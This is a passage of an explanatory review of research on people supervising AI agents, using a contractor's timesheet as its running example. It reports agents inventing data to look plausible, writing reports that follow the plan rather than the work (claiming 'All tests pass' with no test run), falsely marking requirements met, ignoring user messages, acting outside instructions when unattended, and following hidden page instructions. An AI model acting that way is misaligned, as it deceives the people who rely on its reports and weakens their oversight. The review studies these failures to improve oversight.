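Confirming the agent's actions and watching it work both take the contractor's time. She could let it fill in and submit the timesheet by itself and check the result later. To choose, she would need to know how often the agent succeeds with and without her, how much of her time each option takes, how many errors remain, and whether the result is what she wanted. Researchers have measured all of these, but rarely in the same experiment and hardly ever with forms.

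### CowPilot's experiment

In *CowPilot*, Huq, Ou and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison of cooperative and autonomous operation. They built the browser extension that Guo and colleagues later used for their recordings. The agent can run autonomously or in a "CoPilot" mode, in which it explains its next action, waits for up to five seconds and goes ahead unless the user rejects the action or pauses the agent. The user is therefore on the loop, able to intervene, rather than in the loop, where each action would need her approval. If she takes over and later hands control back, the agent receives a record of her steps.

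The researchers chose 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with its own websites for shopping, discussion and software development. In one task, the agent had to find a post in a forum about space and open its comments. The researchers tested two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, and compared both with people working alone. Three of the researchers acted as users.

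| Who did the task | Success rate | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama and a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| A person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, a person who did 15.2% of the steps roughly doubled the agent's success rate. With Llama, a weaker agent, people took fewer than half as many steps as they did alone, but they also succeeded less often than they did alone.

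GPT-4o and a person working together did only slightly better than a person alone. The difference is about five attempts out of 81, if all three users did every task in every mode. The users also knew the system well, and Huq and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the modes may have affected the results. Someone who has already seen where the agent fails knows when to step in. In the CoPilot mode, the agent took the last step in 52% of the tasks, hardly more than the 48% it completed alone. This suggests that people often finished the difficult tasks themselves instead of correcting the agent and letting it continue.

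Huq and colleagues counted steps rather than time, and their users had to watch the agent throughout. In Guo and colleagues' recordings, the ten standard tasks took 117 seconds on average. The agent acted for 93 seconds and the person for 24, about a fifth of the total, but the person may have had to pay attention the whole time. Guo and colleagues didn't time people doing the same tasks alone, so these figures don't show whether the agent saved any time.

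### Results that fit the person's preferences

An agent can meet a benchmark's standard for success and still disappoint the person who requested the task. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared cooperative and autonomous agents on three tasks in which personal preferences or knowledge matter: planning a trip, writing the "related work" section of a research paper and analysing a table of data. In the cooperative condition, the person and the agent shared a workspace, and either could act or send a message at any time. The autonomous agent worked from the initial request alone.

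The researchers first had GPT-4o play the user and gave it facts and preferences that the agent didn't know. Each task had a limit of 30 steps. Agents that worked with this simulated user delivered fewer results, but usually better ones. For trips planned with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, the share of delivered plans fell from 99% to 94%, while their average score rose from 0.58 to 0.68 out of 1. These averages leave out undelivered plans. If undelivered results count as zero, the best collaborative design beat the autonomous agent in only five of the twelve combinations of model and task, and lost in all four that involved data analysis.

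Real users did better, and in 150 sessions with 99 people, every team delivered a result because the people made sure it did. Users preferred the team's result to the autonomous agent's for 86% of the travel plans, 74% of the data analyses and 66% of the related work sections. Part of this advantage comes from information that the autonomous agent never received. The comparison is still fair, since people often can't state all their preferences at the start, but an autonomous agent with a more detailed request might have lost less often. Shao and colleagues also didn't compare the teams with people working alone.

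Communication failures were the most common problem, occurring in 65% of the sessions with real users and 80% of the simulated ones. Agents worked without reporting progress, gave wrong summaries of what they had done or ignored messages. Users who wrote related work sections often had firm ideas about how to organize the papers and had to give instructions step by step. They rated their satisfaction at 3.06 out of 5, barely above neutral. In the timesheet, an ignored message could be worse than no message, because if the contractor writes "leave the design review blank" while the agent is working, she may not look at that row again.

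### Newer agents and the person's time

GPT-4o's 48% is out of date because later agents need much less help. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 scientific papers by running the original code. They made 25 attempts by hand and 25 with an agent based on GPT-5.4. The attempts by hand took 2.11 times as long, and five of them reached the three-hour limit, while none of the attempts with the agent did.

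In 19 of the 25 joint attempts, the agent needed no help after the person had started it. It had instructions to stop and ask if it couldn't solve a problem after two or three tries. In one case, it spent a long time on the wrong approach, then stopped and proposed another, which worked once the person had agreed. Cooperation with a strong agent may be more like this occasional help than the constant watching in CowPilot.

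In this experiment, people with an agent were faster than people without one. The experiment doesn't show how much the people contributed, because the agent never worked without someone available to help. It also doesn't show which results were more accurate, because Nadgir and colleagues had no verified answers for most of what they tried to reproduce. Reproducing research code also differs a great deal from filling in a form.

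The time needed to check an agent's work can cancel out the gain from using it. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave 16 office tasks to 48 hired professionals and four agents. The agents were at least 88.3% faster and more than 90% cheaper, but their work was of lower quality, and they sometimes invented data to produce a plausible result. Invented data are hard to find afterwards because they look like real data.

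Among the professionals who used AI tools, those who fitted AI into their usual way of working were 24.3% faster, while those who had it automate the work were 17.7% slower, mainly because they had to check and correct the output. They chose their own methods, so differences between the people or the tasks may explain part of this gap. Still, when checking is slow, autonomous operation can take the person more time even if the agent itself is fast.

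### The meta-analysis of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on combining people and AI. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compares results across different kinds of task using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

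On average, the combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). Other writers sometimes misstate the second finding. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for example, write that the combinations performed worse than "either alone", which contradicts the first finding.

Much depended on who was better to begin with. When the people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One study used the same design for three tasks, including these two:

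| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identify birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

The average applies only partly to form-filling. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, and in more than 95% of the systems the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. In a shared interface, the agent enters values and clicks, and the person may do no more than correct it. The experiments also measured performance, not whether people kept control of what was done on their behalf. A contractor has to choose between the two beforehand, whereas researchers learn which is better only after testing both.

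The finding about relative ability is more useful. The contractor knows who the design review was for and the agent doesn't, so her decision should improve that row, as with the birds. The agent may copy dates and hours as accurately as she does, so her changes could introduce errors. Giving her the doubtful clients and leaving the copying to the agent therefore makes sense. However, only three of the 106 experiments assigned parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but too uncertain to rule out a loss.

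*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis by the same researchers, offers some support for dividing work between people and AI. AI agents searched for experiments involving generative AI, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations that divided the work did better than others on both measures. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and they checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so it gives a reason to test divided work but does not prove that it helps.

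### When three minutes of attention pay

The contractor can use a simple calculation to decide how to handle her own tasks, which averages over many tasks can't settle. She needs to estimate a few numbers. Suppose a task takes 10 minutes by hand. Checking the agent's result takes two minutes and catches 60% of failures, regardless of who does the check, and she redoes those tasks by hand. Assume that her own work is correct and that the check never rejects a good result. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a theoretical model of when workers hand tasks to AI, also counts the full cost of the task for each error the person finds.

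An agent working alone succeeds 70% of the time. Each task then takes the person

2 + 0.30 × 0.60 × 10 = 3.8 minutes

and 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of the results remain wrong. If she spends three minutes helping during the work, the agent succeeds 90% of the time. Each task takes

3 + 2 + 0.10 × 0.60 × 10 = 5.6 minutes

and 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% remain wrong.

Over 100 tasks, cooperation takes 180 more minutes and prevents eight wrong results, or 22.5 minutes for each. It is worthwhile when a wrong result would take longer than that to fix. In the preprint *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, calls this kind of figure the "break-even defect cost", which is the difference in time divided by the difference in the share of wrong results. If billing the wrong client leads to half an hour of emails and a new invoice, the contractor should cooperate. A wrong label on a private list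 might take a minute to fix, so she can leave the labeling to the agent.

Doing the task by hand takes 4.4 minutes longer than cooperating with the agent, but it avoids the wrong results that still occur in 4% of cooperative tasks. The extra time is worthwhile if an error wastes more than 110 minutes, or more than 220 minutes if she makes mistakes in 2% of the tasks herself.

A count of the time lost to an error must include other people's. The contractor saved 1.8 minutes, but the client's bookkeeper may spend most of the half hour on the error. Lijo warns that timing the task favours people who don't check, because the timing stops before anyone finds their mistakes.

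With these numbers, the contractor's three minutes of help during the work are also more useful than a two-minute check afterwards. If she helped the agent and skipped the final check, she would spend 3 minutes and leave 10% of the results wrong, compared with 3.8 minutes and 12% if the agent worked autonomously and she checked the results. Preventing a failure saves her the ten minutes she would need to redo the task.

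### How the answer moves as agents improve

This table shows what happens if agents get better and three minutes of help still prevent two thirds of the failures. "Alone" means the agent works autonomously, and both ways of working include the final check.

| Success rate alone / together | Person's time alone / together | Wrong results alone / together | Cooperation pays if an error costs more than |
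|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 90% | 3.8 / 5.6 min | 12% / 4% | 22.5 minutes |
| 90% / 96.7% | 2.6 / 5.2 min | 4% / 1.3% | 97.5 minutes |
| 97% / 99% | 2.2 / 5.1 min | 1.2% / 0.4% | 6 hours |
| 99% / 99.7% | 2.1 / 5.0 min | 0.4% / 0.13% | 18.5 hours |

A contractor usually has little reason to keep watching an agent fill in a timesheet after the first few rows. Constant attention can still be worthwhile when the agent is making a large payment or sending a message that could lose the contractor a client.

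Cooperation can also take less time. If the agent asked one well-chosen question that took half a minute and prevented as many failures as three minutes of watching, the break-even point for the 97% agent would fall from six hours to 47.5 minutes. For the 70% agent, the question would save time outright. But these gains depend on the agent asking at the right times. Nadgir and colleagues had five agents report their confidence after each task. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and their confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. An agent like that would ask many questions, often about the wrong rows.

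The case for cooperation is stronger when the check is weaker, and reviewers do miss many errors in finished work. If the check finds only 20% of failures, the first break-even point falls from 22.5 to about 16 minutes.

Lijo also asks when a person should stop checking altogether. In his model, finding an error that is there takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. Checking stops paying when the agent's error rate falls below

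q† = κ / (c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. While the error rate is above it, someone who checks exactly as much as is worthwhile lets through the same share of errors however good the agent is. A better agent saves the checker time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. This result applies to an ideal checker, and Lijo hasn't tested it on people.

A contractor who submits one timesheet a week would need 352 checked results in a row without an error to be 95% sure that an agent's error rate is below the threshold. That would take almost seven years, and by then she would probably have a different agent. A company that processes thousands of similar forms could collect the evidence in days, so it can justify autonomous operation much sooner, even with the same agent.

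### The case for autonomous operation

People often use an agent so they can do something else in the meantime. Eight of the twelve participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to leave the agent running and review its work later. A cooperative agent that has a question at midnight must wait for the user to answer in the morning. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that much of an agent's value comes from not having to inspect every step. Instead, according to the paper, someone has to set the agent's limits beforehand, keep a record while it runs, and validate the result afterwards. For the timesheet, the contractor could let the agent prepare a draft overnight and confirm the submission in the morning.

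In 2026, some unattended agents acted outside their instructions during security evaluations. Those evaluations did not test form-filling, so the contractor can't use them to estimate how likely her agent is to misuse her timesheet.

Scale is a stronger argument for autonomy. With the first set of numbers above, one person could handle about 85 tasks in an eight-hour day by cooperating with an agent, and about 126 by checking the work of autonomous agents. To handle thousands, she would have to check only a sample. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that the supply of agents' work can grow with computing power, while human oversight can't keep up. A second AI system could do the checking, but if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, the results will look more reliable than they are.

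For low-stakes tasks, reviewing a sample of the agents' actions may be enough. A company can check 5% of its autonomous agents' address updates, estimate the error rate and stop the agents if it rises. This doesn't protect the individual whose address is wrong, so it is better suited to tasks where errors are easy to correct than to payments. The sample must be random, because people who check only what looks suspicious will miss plausible errors.

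Autonomy can also help people who can't easily supervise an agent. Someone with limited use of their hands may want an agent because correcting a form is laborious. A blind user gets little from a live picture of the browser, and CowPilot's five-second review period may end before a screen reader finishes describing the next action. Someone filling in a form in a foreign language may be unable to judge the entries. For these people, the alternative to an autonomous agent may be depending on another person.

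Users who don't watch the agent work may still want control over the outcome. Before submitting a form, the agent could read out the recipient, the amount and anything it guessed, then wait as long as the user needs. It could also translate the entries, or let the user send them to someone they trust. Each option lets the user confirm once, at the consequential action, without watching the rest of the work.

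## What people catch and miss when they review an agent's work

The calculations for the contractor's timesheet assumed that a check catches a fixed share of errors, such as 60%. In experiments, people have often caught fewer than that, and many felt confident about answers they had wrongly accepted. The format of an agent's work may make some difference, but so far researchers have had more success making reviews faster than making them more accurate.

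### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Suppose the agent enters Northgate Dental (c17) as the client for "Design review, 2 h", but the contractor has an email from Harbour Books (c22) thanking her for that review. She shows automation bias if she approves the row without opening the email, or if she remembers the email but assumes the agent must have had a reason. If she has forgotten the meeting and nothing on record names the client, she lacks the information to catch the error, and paying more attention to the timesheet would not help.

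According to earlier research summarized in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people may defer to an automated recommendation instead of looking for information themselves, and how far they do so depends on trust, workload and the system's reliability. This bias is hard to recognize from outside when an agent is nearly always right, because its user has a good reason to check less. A single quick approval is therefore not proof of bias. Researchers instead give people a mixture of right and wrong results and count both the wrong results they accept and the right ones they reject, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

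Automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in. Dissanayake and colleagues trace this worry to Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation". A contractor who no longer fills in her own timesheets may also remember less about who each meeting was for.

### Live tasks with Magentic-UI

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people review the work of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, save all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times. (These appear to be the same sessions in which Mozannar and colleagues watched people edit plans and take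 over the browser, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence.)

The person and the agent together got one of nine completed pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

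Ten in twelve measures the agent and the person together, so we can learn little about reviewing from it. Three in six is closer to a measure of what people notice, but six cases are far too few for a reliable rate. The individual errors are more informative. In the wrong pizza order, the participant read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart itself, in the browser beside the log, contained two.

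Other participants had doubts but didn't follow them up. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the point, and added "I'm just gonna trust it." Many people looked mainly at the final answer, and some opened the trace only if that answer seemed unlikely. This is a sensible way to catch a $4,000 aquarium ticket, but it won't catch a wrong client, because Northgate Dental is a plausible entry.

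### Three summaries of finished work

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter formats in a second study. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first. They imagined that they were coming back to a finished task and had to decide whether the agent's answer was right, with the option of replying that there was too little information to tell. The full trace remained available beside each summary:

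- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation summary was a short text in which people could click underlined phrases to see the matching screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each one that the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

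| Format | Wrong answers recognized | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation summary | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but the comparison is weak. Each format had its own three tasks, two of which had wrong answers, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. The scoring also differed, because "insufficient information" counted as a correct reply for both wrong answers in the citation format but for only one of the two in each of the other formats. People also spent over two minutes longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary. Some of the specification's advantage may come from this extra reading.

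The researchers prepared all the summaries by hand. An agent writing its own specification might leave out the assumption that mattered.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote, "The steps it followed from the plan seem logical." Participants in the study by He and colleagues had similarly trusted flawed plans before any work began.

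A general description of the work is usually the same whether the work was done well or badly. For the timesheet it might read "opened the calendar, matched each meeting to a client, filled in the rows". This is true if the agent chose c17 and equally true if it chose c22. A short calculation shows how little such a description is worth as evidence. Let e be the share of rows with a wrong client, w the chance that a wrong row comes with a certain description, and r the chance that a right row does. After reading the description, the contractor should put the probability of an error at

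e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of rows are wrong, and that the agent's process looks reasonable for 90% of wrong rows and 95% of right ones. Seeing a reasonable process lowers the probability of an error only from 2% to 1.9%, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from it. Now suppose the agent adds a note when the calendar doesn't list a client, and that this note appears beside 80% of wrong rows and 5% of right ones. A row with the note has about a 25% chance of being wrong, so it is worth a minute of the reviewer's time, though the other rows may not be.

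Some participants also treated the mere presence of evidence as a reason to believe the answer. One accepted a wrong result because the screenshots contained the information they would have used themselves. Others didn't open all the screenshots. A screenshot of the calendar entry shows that the agent opened it, but the contractor still has to read the screenshot to notice that the entry doesn't name a client.

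The account of the process is also the agent's own text. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the final reports of coding agents with automatic logs of what the agents had done. Over 5,115 sessions, a report mentioned about 9% of the actions on average. This is partly unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. It matters more whether the report still follows the plan when the agent has not. To test this, the researchers reduced each plan P, log L and report R to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running a command, and calculated

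C(R, X) = LCS(R, X) / |R|

Rep = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that appear in the same order in both sequences, and |R| is the length of the report. If Rep is positive, the report is closer to the plan than to the work. Say the timesheet agent planned to read the calendar, fill in the rows and check the totals, but skipped the check. If its report still mentions all three steps, C(R, P) is 1, C(R, L) is 2/3 and Rep is 1/3.

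When agents followed their plans exactly, their reports tended to be closer to the log. The further they departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan (the correlation was 0.55). In some cases the researchers checked by hand, the agent reported "All tests pass" although the log contained no test run. All the sessions involved programming, and the measure compares only types of action, so a report with a positive score can still be right about the result. Even so, a report that matches the approved plan is not independent confirmation that the agent followed it.

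### What requirements and assumptions add

A trace lists what the agent did, but it usually leaves out what the agent looked for and didn't find, and the alternatives it passed over. Participants in the second study wanted to know both, and two of them found errors using the list of assumptions.

The contractor can state requirements before the work starts, for example that every meeting needs a row, but the agent makes assumptions to fill gaps that neither of them foresaw. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that questions about every such gap would overburden people, so the list of assumptions is a place for choices that matter but don't justify an interruption. Because the list shows that the agent chose between two clients for row 8, the contractor can decide which client is right without first having to suspect an error there.

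With the wrong client code in the timesheet, each format would give her something different to work with:

| Format | What she reads about the design review | What she has to do to find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | "Selected c17 in the Client field", among dozens of similar steps | Reach this step, know that c17 is Northgate Dental, and remember that the review was for Harbour Books |
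| Flowchart | "Match meetings to clients" | Open this box and go through all the rows behind it |
| Citation summary | "Entered the design review under Northgate Dental", with a link to the calendar | Follow the link and notice that the entry names no client |
| Specification | "Assumed Northgate Dental for the design review. Harbour Books is also possible." | Decide which client it was |

The wording of the requirements matters as much as the format, because a requirement is useful only if the likely error would violate it. "Every row has a client" would get a check mark despite the wrong row. If the requirement were instead "A calendar entry or email names the client for every row," the wrong row would fail it, and the missing check mark would lead her to the design review.

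Like the marked row in the confirmation dialog, both lists help only if the agent recognizes that it made a choice. In their studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues marked a requirement as met whenever the agent wrote in its trace that it was, even if this was false. Two participants in the third study became suspicious when they saw few or no assumptions. They were right to, since a list can also be empty because the agent failed to notice its assumptions.

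It may also help to show related entries together. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which collects ways of supporting human oversight, people can judge an agent's actions better when it completes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes at once. For the contractor, this unit is the week. Each entry is plausible on its own, but if she sees the week's entries sorted by client, she might notice that Northgate Dental has two design reviews and Harbour Books, whose new catalogue she has been working on, has none.

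### Faster reviews with the same errors missed

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full trace and linked the two, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They used the new interface for four answers and a copy of the ordinary trace for the other four. They had about five minutes per answer, could use the web freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

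| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g, the measure that Vaccaro and colleagues used in their meta-analysis, is an effect size. For two separate sets of results, it is

g = J × (M_new − M_old) / s

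where M_new and M_old are the two averages, s is the standard deviation within the two sets, and J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. For the time, the difference is −41 seconds and s is about 62 seconds, which gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. The researchers treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. By this scale, the new interface had a medium effect on the speed of finding errors, a large one on misplaced confidence and hardly any on accuracy.

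The effect sizes are quite uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new interface could have made people much faster or slightly slower. The interval for participants' confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which only just excludes zero. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because both calculations treat several judgements by the same person as if they came from different people.

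A count based on the published averages shows that the new interface helped less than the 77% suggests. People recognized 13 of the 24 wrong answers and missed 11, both with the ordinary trace and with the new interface. They also rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace but none with the new interface, and this difference accounts for the whole improvement in accuracy.

Their confidence also became less useful as a warning. With the ordinary trace, average confidence was 3.6 among people who accepted a wrong answer and 5.0 among those who accepted a right one. With the new interface, the averages were 4.8 and 4.7. A contractor who rechecks the rows she feels unsure about would no longer benefit from doing so.

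Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks are part of the reason. People also concentrated on what they could check easily, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text. These checks don't reveal omissions. When asked which members of Apple's board had not held top executive positions when they joined, the agent correctly named one person but left out two others. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." The contractor could likewise miss a meeting that the agent left off the timesheet, because there would be no row to check.

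All of these agents are out of date. The answers in the second study came from GPT-4o and those in the third from GPT-5, and the researchers don't name the model in the first. A current agent would probably get the aquarium prices right more often than two times in twelve, but how well people recognize the remaining errors depends on how plausible those errors look. The participants also knew they were there to judge answers, and half the answers in the third study were wrong. At work, errors are rarer and checking takes time from other tasks. Several participants admitted they would make less effort in everyday life.

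### Confidence in a larger experiment

Dissanayake and colleagues tested more people, though with a coding agent instead of a browser agent. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and contained a "silent defect", an error that the checks did not detect, in the other two. Participants knew from the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

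The participants easily identified the errors that made a check fail, but they resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who had resolved the defect were barely more confident. The contractor is in a similar position when the form accepts c17. Because c17 is an allowed value, the browser shows no error, and the successful entry looks like evidence that the row is right.

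Knowing the subject helped reviewers more than experience with AI agents, which made no measurable difference. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners resolved 17%, though both groups were small. If this carries over to timesheets, a contractor who remembers her week is a better reviewer than an assistant who works with agents every day.

People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference must be time spent repairing the code, so it doesn't show that five more minutes of looking would have been enough. When people resolved the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, which fits with reading and thinking. A system that measures care by counting clicks could therefore rate the most careful reviewers as inactive.

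Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, out of 5, on the one they caught. This suggests that it would be better to ask the contractor "Where did you see that this was for Northgate Dental?" than "Are you sure?", because she would probably say yes to the second question for any row of the timesheet. If she were asked the first question about the design review, she would find that she had no evidence.

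### Standards that change during a task

So far, "right" has meant matching a known answer, but participants' standards were less fixed in the first Magentic-UI study. Some added dishes to the order once they had seen the menu, and others wanted a different format after the agent had delivered the one they had asked for. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". Three people noticed that the aquarium charged different prices on different days. One wanted to use the average, one the highest price and one the weekend price, so no single answer could have been right for all three.

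Like the toothpaste buyer in Guo and colleagues' recordings, people may discover a preference only when they see a result that goes against it. They also learn from the task what is possible and how much effort a better result would take. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that people will need to review agents' work even as models improve, since a better model can't follow a preference that its user has not yet formed. Their second and third studies avoided this difficulty by using questions with fixed answers, so the scores measure only part of a reviewer's work.

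The contractor is free to change some of the standards for her timesheet. When she sees the week's total, she may decide not to charge for a short phone call, or to describe her work in more detail. Several participants wanted to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent redo the work, which would suit such decisions well. But whether Northgate Dental owes her for two hours is a matter of fact, and late on a Friday she may be tired enough to accept "probably Northgate" as the client code. She would do well to write down requirements of this kind before she sees the result.

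The agent's assumptions about the same family also changed with the page. The Seattle Children's Museum shows all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington. The aquarium makes residents tick a box, and there the agent consistently assumed that the family lived elsewhere. In both cases the agent took the easiest path through the page, and a site's designers can control which path that is.

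### Pages designed to manipulate

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer users against their interests, for example with a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 types in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. For each type, they built a website modelled on a well-known shop, social network or video service, added one dark pattern, and set an ordinary task, such as buying a product or posting a comment.

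Six agents first did the tasks alone. Four were general language models connected to a browser (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), and two were finished products, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and OpenAI's Operator. All six resisted false urgency, shaming and claims that a product was nearly sold out. But they seldom mentioned manipulation in their recorded reasoning, and none recognized more than six of the 16 patterns. GPT-4o avoided one pattern only because it was "selecting the first item with a reasonable price".

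Even when agents recognized a pattern, they often did nothing about it if avoiding it would have taken an extra step. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 noticed a ticked box for sharing the user's information but left it ticked, reasoning that nothing more needed to be done there. In another task, Claude 3.7 saw a duplicate item that the site had secretly added to the cart and went to the checkout anyway. Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the patterns and stopping to ask the user in the other five.

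Tang and colleagues then recruited 22 people without telling them what the study was about. Each person did eight of the tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They approved the agent's actions by letting the video run, or rejected them by skipping the task. For seven of the 16 tasks, the table shows the share of people who avoided the pattern and what Operator did in the first part of the study.

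| Dark pattern | People alone | People overseeing Operator | Operator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra item in the cart | 70% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Misleading claims about what other people do | 100% | 91% | Avoided it |
| A harmful default setting | 33% | 80% | Asked the user |
| A confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% | Asked the user |
| Forced disclosure of data | 25% | 50% | Asked the user |
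| Important information disguised as unimportant | 20% | 33% | Asked the user |
| An optional account that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% | Asked the user |

Averaged over all 16 tasks, people avoided 72% of the patterns when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. Tang and colleagues' figures show that oversight improved the result in ten tasks, tied at 100% in four and made it worse in two, although they write that it helped in 14. Each percentage comes from about 11 people, so the two worse results could easily be due to chance.

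Much of the improvement probably came from the agent. In the 11 tasks where Operator had avoided the pattern by itself, at least 91% of its overseers avoided it too. In the five where it had stopped to ask, the average was only 54%, compared with 33% for people doing the same tasks alone. If the recordings followed the same course as the first tests, the agent passed the hardest decisions to people, who then failed to avoid the pattern nearly half the time. Participants also became more cautious as overseers and often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Giving up a purchase avoids its hidden conditions, but it also leaves the person without the product.

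The researchers found three costs of this kind of oversight:

- People looked only at the part of the page the agent was using. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. One participant accepted the trash bags that Operator had picked, and realized only on returning to the site that they might be too small.
- Following the agent was tiring. Eight participants described switching back and forth between its written plan and the live page, and missing actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.
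- People felt that they had lost control over choices they cared about. They were glad to let the agent type in their address, but they were annoyed when it chose between several suitable products without asking.

This study is limited too, because its participants watched videos, used invented personal data and had no money at stake, and its agents date from early 2025. Real pages often combine several dark patterns, and real overseers can take over the browser.

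A form designed without malice can cause the same mistake. If a timesheet form fills in the last client used on each new row, an agent that leaves filled fields alone will keep c17 as the client for the design review. The agent's report will contain no decision about the client, because the agent never made one. The contractor will find nothing suspicious in the trace, and if she follows the agent's cursor, she may not look at the Client field.

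Web pages can also contain hidden instructions that an agent follows as if they came from its user, so a reviewer needs some information that does not come through the agent. Tang and colleagues suggest marking on the page itself which sections the agent read, which options it considered and which pre-ticked boxes it found. The first two marks still depend on the agent's account. An ordinary program could do some of this work without the agent by listing every default that nobody changed, adding up the hours in the calendar, and placing each calendar entry beside its row. The contractor would then see "Design review, 2 h" next to "Northgate Dental" and could notice that the client's name did not come from her calendar. She would have to look in her email or ask the two clients to find out whose review it was.

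## What repeated approval does to oversight

Most people in these experiments judged an agent's work in a single session and knew that this was their job. A contractor who uses an agent every week has to answer the same question, "Submit these hours?", repeatedly while she has other things to do. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from having to approve many actions. The best measurements come from coding agents, which ask before they run a command or change a file. Many are from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code.

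### How often people approve

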